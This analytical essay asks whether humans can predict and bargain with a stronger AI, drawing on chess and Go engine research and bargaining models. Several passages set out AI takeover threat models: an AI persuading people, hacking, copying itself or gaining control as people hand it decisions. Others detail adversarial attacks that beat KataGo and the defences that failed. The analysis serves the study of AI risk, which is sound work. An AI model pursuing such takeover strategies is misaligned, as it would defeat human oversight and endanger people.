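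The better-known result, that the least skilled overrate themselves the most, faces a serious statistical objection. Anyone who scores near the bottom has far more room to guess too high than too low. Self-estimates also track real scores only loosely, so an extreme group's estimates will be closer to the middle than its scores are, an effect called regression to the mean. *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (Gaze, 2023) describes giving 1,154 imaginary people random test scores and random self-ratings. The bottom quarter overrated themselves by 37.5 percentile points.

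Kruger and Dunning knew about regression, and replied that it can't explain why the bottom group's errors were so much larger than the top group's. But regression together with people's general tendency to think they are above average explains most of that difference. In their study of logical reasoning, the average student claimed a test score at the 61st percentile. If every student had claimed that, the bottom quarter would have been 49 points too high and the top quarter 25 points too low, compared with actual errors of 50 and 18 points.

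Later researchers have mostly been more sceptical of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Gaze reports that in a test of scientific literacy, only 16.5% of the students in the bottom quarter significantly overestimated themselves. *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect* (Gignac, 2024) calls it a negligible influence on a limited segment of the population, and a study of creative ability is titled *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*. A defence of the effect in the magazine The Psychologist cites a 2021 study in which the people worst at spotting fake news showed little awareness of this and were the most willing to share false stories. Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, whose article prompted the defence, maintained in the same magazine that statistical artefacts produce the pattern, and that good and poor performers don't differ in how well they monitor themselves.

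The objection weakens the grading result less, because that result doesn't depend on self-ratings. Sorting students by one noisy test would, if anything, make the two groups look more alike than they are. The objection also weakens Kruger and Dunning's last experiment less than it weakens their charts. They gave half of 140 students about ten minutes of training in a type of logic puzzle that most people confidently get wrong. Before the training, the weakest of these students thought they had solved 5.3 of 10 puzzles. Afterwards their estimate fell to 1.0, while the estimate of the weakest students without training rose from 5.8 to 6.3. The bottom quarter had solved 0.3 on average. Learning how to solve the puzzles let the trained students see that they had failed, as the overlap argument predicts. But ten minutes was enough only because the puzzles share one trick, and nobody can learn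 to play chess like an engine that quickly.

### Overrating oneself with a rating in hand

Unlike students guessing their class rank, who have little to go on, tournament chess players have a public rating that changes with every event. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin et al., 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, they put their ability 89 Elo points above their actual rating. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top-rated players were accurate.

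A year later, Heck and colleagues found that only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. This counts against the defence that these players were improving and their official ratings had not yet caught up.

An 89-point lead gives an expected score of about 62.5% under the Elo formula. If two equally strong sides each overrate themselves by that much, their estimates of their own chances sum to 1.25. In Fearon's bargaining model, if fighting has a cost of 0.1 for each side, no deal is possible when that sum exceeds 1.2. A bias of the size found in experienced chess players could therefore start a fight between equals. The bias matters much less in a lopsided contest. Humans with a true chance of 5% who overrated themselves by 89 points would put their chance at about 8%, far below the 25% above which no deal is possible.

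These results concern how people judge themselves. A player can judge an opponent's strength perfectly and still get the gap between them wrong by misjudging their own strength. The players Heck and colleagues surveyed might have been able to estimate a stranger's rating accurately from a few games, but the survey didn't test this.

The players may also have known their level and just been hopeful. In *Unskilled and optimistic*, Simons (2013) asked competitive bridge players to predict their results before each session for two months. They knew how good they were relative to the others in their club and remembered their past results without bias, but still predicted better results than they got. The weaker players were again the most overconfident, and feedback after every session did not remove the error. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) had already found the same overconfidence among players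 in real chess and poker tournaments. Simons interprets the bridge results as a form of irrational optimism. Teaching people to recognise a stronger opponent's skill would not correct that, because they would still expect to do unusually well this time.

### Thinking one step further

Game theory gives the clearest reason to expect that the strong can read the weak. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the others. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best reply. A level-2 player works out what a level-1 player would do and chooses the best reply to that, and so on. The level-1 player never does the level-2 calculation and doesn't expect anyone else to. A player who can compute a weaker player's choice can also copy it, and there is a formal proof that a sharper agent can pass as a peer.

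Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, tested this with 780 students. In groups of three, each student chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to 70% of the group's average won six dollars. Each group played ten rounds. Suppose the average in the previous round was 50. In their model, a level-0 player copies that average. A level-1 player expects the other two to choose 50 and should choose 30, since the group's average is then about 43 and 70% of that is about 30. A level-2 player expects the others to choose 30 and should choose 18, and a level-3 player expects them to choose 18 and should choose 11. If everyone reasons without limit and expects the others to do so, they all choose 0.

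Before the game, Gill and Prowse gave everyone a test of abstract reasoning and told each group which of its members had scored in the top half of their session and which in the bottom half. On average, the more able students reasoned at a higher level when their opponents were more able. The less able students did not adjust, though they had the same information about their opponents.

The researchers also used their model to estimate how much money each type of student lost by not playing the most profitable strategy. Less able students lost $5.75 when they played against each other and $7.75 in groups that included abler players, so their misjudgements were more expensive against stronger opponents. The abler students lost about $4.60 in either case. However, the two halves of a student sample differ little in ability, and the amounts are estimates from a fitted model.

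Thinking further ahead does not always help. Suppose a level-0 player chooses 50, a level-1 player chooses 30 and a level-3 player chooses 11. The average is 30.3, so the target, 70% of the average, is 21.2. The level-1 player wins by missing the target by 8.8, while the level-3 player misses by 10.2. A level-2 player in the level-3 player's place would have chosen 18 and won. The level-3 player can compute what every other player would do, but has overestimated how far ahead they think. A perfectly logical player who assumed that the others were perfectly logical too would choose 0 and miss by even more. Level-k reasoning therefore lets a stronger player simulate a weaker one, but the stronger player still has to find out how far ahead the weaker one thinks.

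### Chess engines as judges of people

Chess offers a much larger test of the same question, with programs far stronger than any student. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) measured how often various programs chose the move a human had played in games between Lichess players rated from 1100 to 1999. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth. Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

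The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on games between players in a different 100-point rating band. Each version was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from, with a peak accuracy between about 51% and 53%. Maia played far weaker chess than Stockfish or the strongest Leela but was clearly better at predicting human moves.

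Chess sites often create easier opponents by limiting how many moves ahead Stockfish can look, but this did not make it play more like a human. The strongest version of Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players' moves better than most of the weakened versions did. Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points when it was allowed to look ahead a little before answering, presumably because the search found good moves that the human had missed.

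Among programs not trained on human games, stronger ones did predict human moves better. Weak early versions of Leela matched at most 26% of human moves, and the share rose steadily to 46% as Leela got stronger. People try to play good moves and often succeed, so a program that finds good moves will often match theirs. Maia was much weaker than Leela but matched several percentage points more because it was trained on human games.

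Strength doesn't give a bigger advantage because an engine that predicts a human's move by naming its own is right whenever the two choose the same move, and a human who predicts the engine this way is right in exactly the same cases. If Stockfish matches 41% of a group's moves, then members of that group would guess 41% of Stockfish's moves in those positions by naming their own. This is true however large the gap in strength. To predict the other side better than it predicts you, you need some model of how it differs from you.

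Contrary to the usual belief, the Maia version trained on 1100-rated players predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted those of 1100-rated players. The latter pairing was the least accurate of all, at 46%. Strong players are easier to predict because they make more good moves, and good moves are easier to predict than bad ones because there are many ways to go wrong. *Otter* (2026), a newer program that also uses the clock and the earlier moves, predicts 54.7% of moves by players rated up to 1600 and 57.1% by players in its highest group.

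A stronger player can tell where a weaker one is likely to go wrong. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied 24.6 million chess positions from fast amateur games and 880,000 from games by top players. Each position had at most six pieces, few enough that computers have worked out the perfect result of every move. For a given number of legal moves, people generally blundered more often when more of those moves would throw away a win or a draw. Measures of a position's difficulty predicted blunders significantly better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. A perfect player who knew nothing about the opponent could therefore steer the game towards positions where people tend to fail. Some developers have since trained engines to exploit human errors when giving a handicap.

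### Newer models and what they learn from

Maia's successors have become better at predicting people's moves, mainly by using more information about the players and the game. *Maia-2* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine versions with one network that takes both players' ratings as input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which processes the whole game so far as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which uses the current position and the seven before it. The paper also compares these programs on the same 884,049 positions from online blitz games.

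| Program | Learned from | Uses earlier positions or moves | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, version nearest the player's rating | Human games | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human games | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly text | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | Human games | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Human games | Yes | 57.1% |

A perfect score is impossible because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Earlier moves help because they show a player's plans and weaknesses. A version of Otter that sees only the current position matches 47.6% of players' moves, and adding the game's history and timing raises this to 55.2%.

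*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. Training on one person's games can improve predictions of that person's moves further. *Matilda* reports that this added 4 to 5 points for an earlier Maia, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia was often better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a more recent method that compares a new player with well-documented ones and needs only about 20 games. In Go, a version of the strong program KataGo has similarly learned to imitate people of different ranks.

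In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used Maia-2 to test whether a program has to be weak to imitate weak players well. If it does, a superhuman AI would be poorly suited to the task. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when told to play like a weak player but found the best move when told to play like a strong one. Simple classifiers could read 172 facts about these positions, such as whether a piece was under threat, from Maia-2's internal states with about 96% accuracy at every skill setting.

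Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of move. At the lowest skill setting, this raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83%. Maia-2's internal state evidently represents the threat even when the model predicts that a weak player will overlook it. The experiment shows that one network can encode a better player's knowledge and still predict a worse player's moves. It doesn't cover superhuman programs, because Maia-2 plays no better than a strong amateur.

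### When experts forget what it is like not to know

Human experts make a related mistake when they can't properly imagine not knowing something, which leads them to overrate people who know less. Psychologists and economists call this the *curse of knowledge*. For example, a teacher skips a step that seems obvious, or a grandmaster expects an amateur to see a threat that the amateur will miss.

Kruger and Dunning's top students showed something close to this. On the grammar test, they estimated their own number of correct answers accurately (16.9, when the real figure was 16.4) but put themselves almost 20 percentile points too low, which means they overrated their classmates. Kruger and Dunning attribute this to the *false-consensus effect*, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* describes the same tendency among the most successful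 pupils, who assume that their peers know about as much as they do.

After grading five tests, the top students corrected much of this error, while the bottom students saw the same range of tests and corrected none of theirs. This contrast is the study's best evidence for an asymmetry between strong and weak, since both groups had misjudged where they stood before they saw other students' work. The top students could learn from weaker work because they knew the right answers, but the bottom students learned little from stronger work because they could not tell why it was better.

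A Go program's estimate of its winning chances contains the same mistake, because the program calculates it as if the opponent were equally strong.

### Language models

Chess programs have to learn about people from scratch, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* points out that GPT-3.5 was never intended to play chess. The model still predicted human moves better than Maia-2, although it had the advantage of seeing the earlier moves.

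Recent research on other kinds of behaviour points the same way. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) assumes that people's habits of thought suit the problems they usually meet. Researchers used to describe those problems by hand, but the new approach gets this information from language models and trains a system on it. Across 15 experiments on human learning and decision-making, the system predicted individual choices better than established psychological models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper reporting that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

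Language models also seem to show a version of the curse of knowledge. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites a paper titled *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*, which describes in its title an error much like the one Kruger and Dunning's top students made. Another title, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), suggests why a model's own choices may be a poor guide to a person's. A model that decides well and learns differently from people has to set aside its own preferences to predict what people will do, as Maia-2 does when it predicts a blunder.

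It is unclear how far these successes extend beyond the laboratory. For more than eighty years, research on risky choice has mostly described the options in exact numbers, and *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) notes that people rarely get such descriptions in real life. A government's decision about whether to resist an AI would resemble these experiments even less, because it would be unusual and perhaps made only once, and nobody has 5,000 earlier examples of it.

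### Strength or data

*Chessformer* comes close to separating the effect of strength from the effect of data. Monroe and colleagues trained two sets of networks with the same design. One set learned from human blitz games, and the largest of these networks became Maia-3, the best predictor of human moves. The other learned from games that Leela, a leading superhuman engine, had played against itself. It made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The main difference between the two sets was the games they learned from.

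In chess, the ability to read weaker players comes mostly from data about them. Strength adds a good first guess, knowledge of where mistakes are possible and, in Gill and Prowse's experiment, the ability to adjust to an opponent. The strong do have an advantage in reading the weak, but it depends on having such data, since a superhuman program without data on people predicts them less well than a mediocre program trained on it.

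The weaker side cannot close the gap just by collecting data. People already have millions of games by superhuman engines, and can follow many of the moves without seeing why they work. The games can show how often an engine wins, and a program trained on them can learn to predict its moves, but a person still needs skill or a trustworthy tool to understand them. A strong AI trained on human writing has both the ability and much of the data, so in familiar situations it can probably read people better than they can read it. Its advantage should be smaller where there are few records of human behaviour.

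A settlement could become harder to reach if the stronger side got better at reading the weaker one. Suppose that an AI would beat humans with probability 0.95, that humans put their own chance at 0.30, and that, as before, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. If the AI overrates people and puts its own chance at 0.85, the two estimates sum to 1.15 and a deal is possible. If it then studies people and corrects its estimate to 0.95, the sum rises to 1.25 and no deal is possible unless humans correct their estimate too.

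## Can one foresee defeat without knowing how it will come?

A beginner playing a chess engine can't predict its moves but can still be confident of losing. This is an example of *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident that it will achieve its goals. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He never did, and when he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

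In Fearon's bargaining model, each side needs only a probability of winning. If Vingean uncertainty is justified outside chess, people could assign themselves a low probability of beating an AI without knowing how it would defeat them.

### Why the moves are unpredictable

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work, argues that anyone who plays chess worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. If you could predict where Deep Blue would move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it does. A weaker player can predict some of the moves, but one unforeseen move can decide a game.

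A reader of the entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That would take an absurdly long time, and the principle only covers predictions made without a machine's help. The exception for machine help still matters, because someone with a copy of a program can predict its moves without being good at the game.

Reliably predicting the result requires knowing what the opponent is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it chose them, so they knew it would steer towards winning positions. Someone who misunderstood its aim would have predicted the wrong result with equal confidence.

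### RandomBlue

A thought experiment shows that an observer can be unsure of a chess program's moves yet confident of the game's result, even though the moves determine the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, then picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for the next move of either program, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

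Suppose the observer gives move A a 60% chance, move B 30% and move C 10% in each of 100 positions. If these forecasts are accurate on average and Deep Blue always finds the best move, Deep Blue plays C in ten of the positions, the ten in which C is best. RandomBlue also plays C about ten times, but in positions picked by chance, so C is the best move in only about one of them. Across all three moves, RandomBlue finds the best one about 46 times in 100 (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Its other 54 moves are all worse than what Deep Blue would have played.

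The observer's probabilities leave out the link between the move and the position. Unlike RandomBlue's choice, Deep Blue's depends on facts about the position that the observer can't work out. Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules would not need to be uncertain about Deep Blue's moves.

If Deep Blue plays a move that looked poor, the observer should therefore conclude that the move is better than it looked, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just poor. The professionals who took AlphaGo's soft moves for mistakes judged them a little as if RandomBlue had played them.

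But the two programs are equally unpredictable by construction, so the observer's belief that Deep Blue is the strong one must be based on something other than their unpredictability.

### The Stockfish argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to superhuman AI in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer "in some respects, but not in every respect". They write that Stockfish 17 is "better at steering a chessboard than we are". They could not predict its moves without being at least as good at chess, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same holds for AIs that steer the real world. The smarter such an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions, but the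 easier it is to predict that it will end up where it was steering.

In a note, they explain how beliefs about the outcome can rest on more than the moves one foresees. The rules of chess determine which positions are won, but no human or program can see all the consequences of those rules. A stronger player knows more of them. When that player makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns that they had missed some consequence, and should adjust their expectations about the result.

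The argument shows which side is stronger, but not by how much. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 Elo points for Stockfish 18 over Stockfish 17, which corresponds to an expected score of about 57% against the older version. A beginner would be equally confident of losing to either.

AISafety.info, an introductory site about the risks of AI, makes the same argument with the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen in place of Stockfish, but adds that it matters only where there are many complex strategies for a better searcher to find. A person who knows the basic strategy for noughts and crosses can always draw, even against a superintelligence. According to the site, the real world is easily complex enough for the argument to apply. Its list of what an AI could do includes making money, persuading people, breaking into computers, copying itself and developing weapons, as well as things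 that nobody has thought of.

### What the confidence rests on

The beginner's certainty about Stockfish comes from chess engines' record, not from the argument about moves. Engines have played a huge number of games under the same rules, from the same starting position, against people who were trying to beat them. Without that record, the beginner would have no reason to treat the program as Deep Blue rather than RandomBlue.

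In chess, past games help predict who will win, but no such record exists for a conflict between humanity and an AI. The rules are not fixed, the two sides don't start out equal, and it may not even be clear what counts as winning. A prediction of defeat therefore has to be based on something else.

AISafety.info notes that humans would defeat the world's chimpanzees even if the two species were equal in number, although chimpanzees are physically stronger. This is evidence that intelligence can outweigh strength, but it is one case, and humans owe much of their advantage to tools and knowledge built up over many generations. A new AI might get that knowledge from human writing, but it would not automatically have the tools.

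People can also judge an agent's ability from what it makes. If they found a well-designed alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that its builders were highly intelligent without knowing what the machine was for, because such cables carry electricity well for almost any purpose. A device is easier to judge than a chess move because people can check whether it works before they understand why.

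The most obvious substitute for a record is success in many separate fields. If an AI outperformed people at programming, persuasion, science and military planning, that would be some evidence about how it would do in a conflict that draws on all of them, but it wouldn't give us a probability of winning. Suppose a plan needs five steps and the AI has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 59% chance of working. With three such plans, the chance that at least one works is 93% if the plans are independent, but still only 59% if all three would fail for the same reason.

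In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiply ten probabilities in this way to forecast how soon AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work. They warn that the method almost guarantees a low answer, and that it misleads if the forecaster overlooks parallel routes to the same result. Both warnings apply to forecasts of a conflict. People could use tests in separate fields to estimate how likely an AI is to succeed at each step, but not to learn how many routes it has or whether those routes share a weakness.

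Success in many fields is thus decent evidence about direction, provided that people and the AI start from comparable positions.

### Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that starting positions matter far more than the chess comparison suggests. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he first doubts that an all-round superintelligence is possible, because being good at some things makes it harder to be good at others. He then supposes an AI a hundred times smarter than humans at every kind of problem they solve. It would beat him at chess from the normal starting position. But if it had only its king and pawns, Hoel, who says he is not a practised player, could trade off the pieces and win easily, because the AI would have no winning line to find, however intelligent it was.

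Hoel expects this to happen more often in complex games. He thinks a thirty-second head start would probably let great human players consistently beat an AI at StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time. The AI may think a hundred times faster, but its game doesn't run any faster. As games become more complex, small disturbances grow, predictions become less reliable, and numbers and resources matter more. Hoel argues that people overrate intelligence because they usually see its effect in contests where everything else is equal.

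His last example is an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat all of humanity. He compares it to a StarCraft match in which the AI starts with a single drone and human bases cover the rest of the map. He argues that an AI that can't predict next week's weather could not steer billions of people and their armies either, and that if it were intelligent, it would know it could not win.

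Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise argue from chess programs that superintelligence is not omnipotence. They point out that all technologies have physical limits. Building a chip factory or a power station takes time and equipment however clever the designer is. They also expect AI to improve itself more slowly at tasks it can learn only by acting in the real world, because it can't practice them millions of times as it can chess.

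A Go match in July 2026 shows that Hoel is right about starting positions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap and beat KataGo over three games. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, the stones gave Shin an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within twenty seconds. KataGo still won one game. The chess experiments that set skill against extra pieces measure this trade-off more carefully.

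### Options that nobody can list

In the comments under Hoel's essay, one reader argued that controlling a complicated system doesn't require predicting it, because one can make a plan that works whatever the weather. The same reader thought an AI would have little reason to conquer the world, since surviving in a safe niche is easier. Another thought people would hand over control by letting AI make more and more decisions until they could not manage without it. The AI would then start with most of the map, given to it by people, rather than with a single drone.

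I find the last reply the most damaging to Hoel's example, which fixes the starting position at the worst possible one for the AI.

A program with no allies would be in serious trouble, but an AI that already ran factories, software and supply chains at people's request would not be.

A more general reply is that people can't list everything a smarter agent might do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in a field if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable within a game but easily containable in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

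In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Yudkowsky's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

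This weakens Hoel's chess example, in which everyone can count the AI's pieces and knows how each one moves. Yudkowsky points out that even a game of noughts and crosses takes place in the real world. A program that found a way onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Hoel can be sure of beating an AI that has a king and eight pawns only because he is sure it will do nothing except make legal chess moves.

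Uncontainability means we can't conclude that there is no winning strategy just because nobody can think of one, but it doesn't show that one exists. An 11th-century engineer who ruled out both the air conditioner and the perpetual motion machine would have been wrong only about the air conditioner. Yudkowsky also notes that an agent can be unpredictable without being more capable, if it searches among options that people find hard to think about.

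Hoel predicts a human victory without knowing the moves. He can do so in chess because players with an enormous material advantage have a long record of winning. No such record exists for Conquer the World, so his confidence has the same gap as the confidence he criticises. The disagreement is ultimately about how much of the AI's starting position people can see and control, which neither chess nor StarCraft can settle.

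### How weak players beat KataGo

Even a long record can mislead. By 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the *adversary*, to beat it. The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. This is the exception to Vinge's Principle, because the adversary could anticipate a much better player by consulting a copy of that player.

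The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched program, found a more serious flaw. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home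 computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary is terrible at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's site, records that Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any novice who doesn't know the trick. Elo ratings can't describe this circle. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo, and the novice would have to be rated higher still.

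People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the Go server KGS, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero, a different superhuman program. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these results, puts him at about amateur 6 dan, a strong amateur rank but well below a top professional.

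*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) contrasts Pelrine's wins with Lee Sedol's remark that Go programs are an "entity that cannot be defeated". The forum post's title goes too far the other way, because KataGo is superhuman against everyone who plays conventionally, though it loses to some people who don't. The capability gap between Pelrine and KataGo reversed when he learned one plan.

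Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before. Years of games had shown how KataGo did against opponents who were trying to play well, but almost nothing about how it would do against an opponent whose otherwise bad moves exploited these flaws.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its practice games with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023, the program beat the original adversary in all 50 games while examining only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

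*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network evaluated groups of stones by a local rule that failed on large rings, so the researchers built a Go program around a vision transformer, which is better suited to relating distant parts of the board.

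New attackers beat all three. The table shows the results of ring attacks, each by an attacker trained against the program it faced. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
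| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the attacker uses them to revive a dead group. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

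In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) had more success with a network that combines the older design with transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, it cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. However, this tested the network against an old attack, which is easier to defend against than a new one.

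KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread complicated fights less often. No one seems to have published a test of them against newly trained ring attacks. Their better play in ordinary games is weak evidence that they would resist such attacks, because KataGo was already superhuman in ordinary games when the adversary beat it.

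Chess players used to beat engines with special tactics, but such wins became rarer as engines improved. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes how Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008 by blocking the position and getting the engine to attack too hard. A hidden weakness may therefore shrink as a program gets stronger, as in chess, or survive for years, as in Go, and one can't tell from the program's ordinary results which will happen.

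### What a hidden weakness is worth

Someone who knew only KataGo's record would have predicted with great confidence that it would beat Pelrine, and would have been wrong. The Stockfish argument therefore also requires that the opponent not know of a weakness that earlier opponents missed. This condition is even harder to check in an open-ended conflict, where there is no record at all.

But the weaker side should not count on finding such a weakness. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could lose to as often as they liked. This took about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Developers often have copies of their AI systems too, so they might be able to do some of the same. But nobody can rehearse a real conflict thousands of times, and an AI that learned from its losses might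 not fall for the same trick fifteen times in a row, as KataGo in effect did against Pelrine.

A hidden weakness could also make a settlement harder to reach. Suppose an AI has a flaw it doesn't know about and puts its chance of winning at 0.95, while humans who have found the flaw put theirs at 0.60. These estimates add up to 1.55, far above the threshold of 1.2 in the earlier examples, so no deal is possible. The humans could correct the AI's estimate by demonstrating the flaw. But Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against any one known attack, so the humans would probably lose the advantage they were trying to prove.

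## How much do wins, losses and handicaps reveal?

KataGo's record misled people because almost nobody had played against it in the one way that worked. Game records also have a simpler limit, even when neither side has a hidden weakness.

The *floor* is the lowest ability that fits a set of observations, and the *ceiling* is the highest. If humans lose every game to an AI, the results set a floor on how much stronger it is than they are, but no ceiling.

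### What a losing streak proves

Suppose that the weaker side has the same chance *p* of winning every game, that no result affects the next one, and that there are no draws. The chance of losing *n* games in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed run less than 5% likely. The highest chance per game that survives this test is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

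and the Elo formula turns it into the smallest gap that fits the run:

gap = 400 × log₁₀((1 − *p*) / *p*).

After five losses, *p* could still be as high as 45%, which means that the run excludes only gaps below about 34 points.

| Losses in a row | Highest chance per game | Smallest gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 34 |
| 10 | 26% | 183 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 516 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1,009 |
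| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,409 |

By this standard, it takes at least five straight wins to show even which player is stronger, because a player of equal strength would lose four in a row one time in sixteen. Fan Hui's five formal losses to AlphaGo are just enough. Lee Sedol's three opening losses are not, since he could have been 94 points stronger than AlphaGo and still had a 5% chance of losing all three. If Master's many opponents are treated as a single player, its sixty straight wins rule out a gap below about 516 points.

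For long runs, *p* is close to 3/*n*, so a run ten times as long raises the floor by about 400 points. This soon becomes impractical, because someone who played ten games a day would need 27 years to lose 100,000 of them and would then know only that the gap was above roughly 1,800 points.

The same arithmetic explains why losses alone can't set an upper limit on the opponent's strength. At a true gap of 1,600 points, the weaker side wins about one game in 10,000, so it has about a 90% chance of losing all of its first 1,000 games. At a gap of 3,000 points, that chance is almost 100%. A player who loses 1,000 games in a row therefore learns almost nothing about which of these two opponents they faced.

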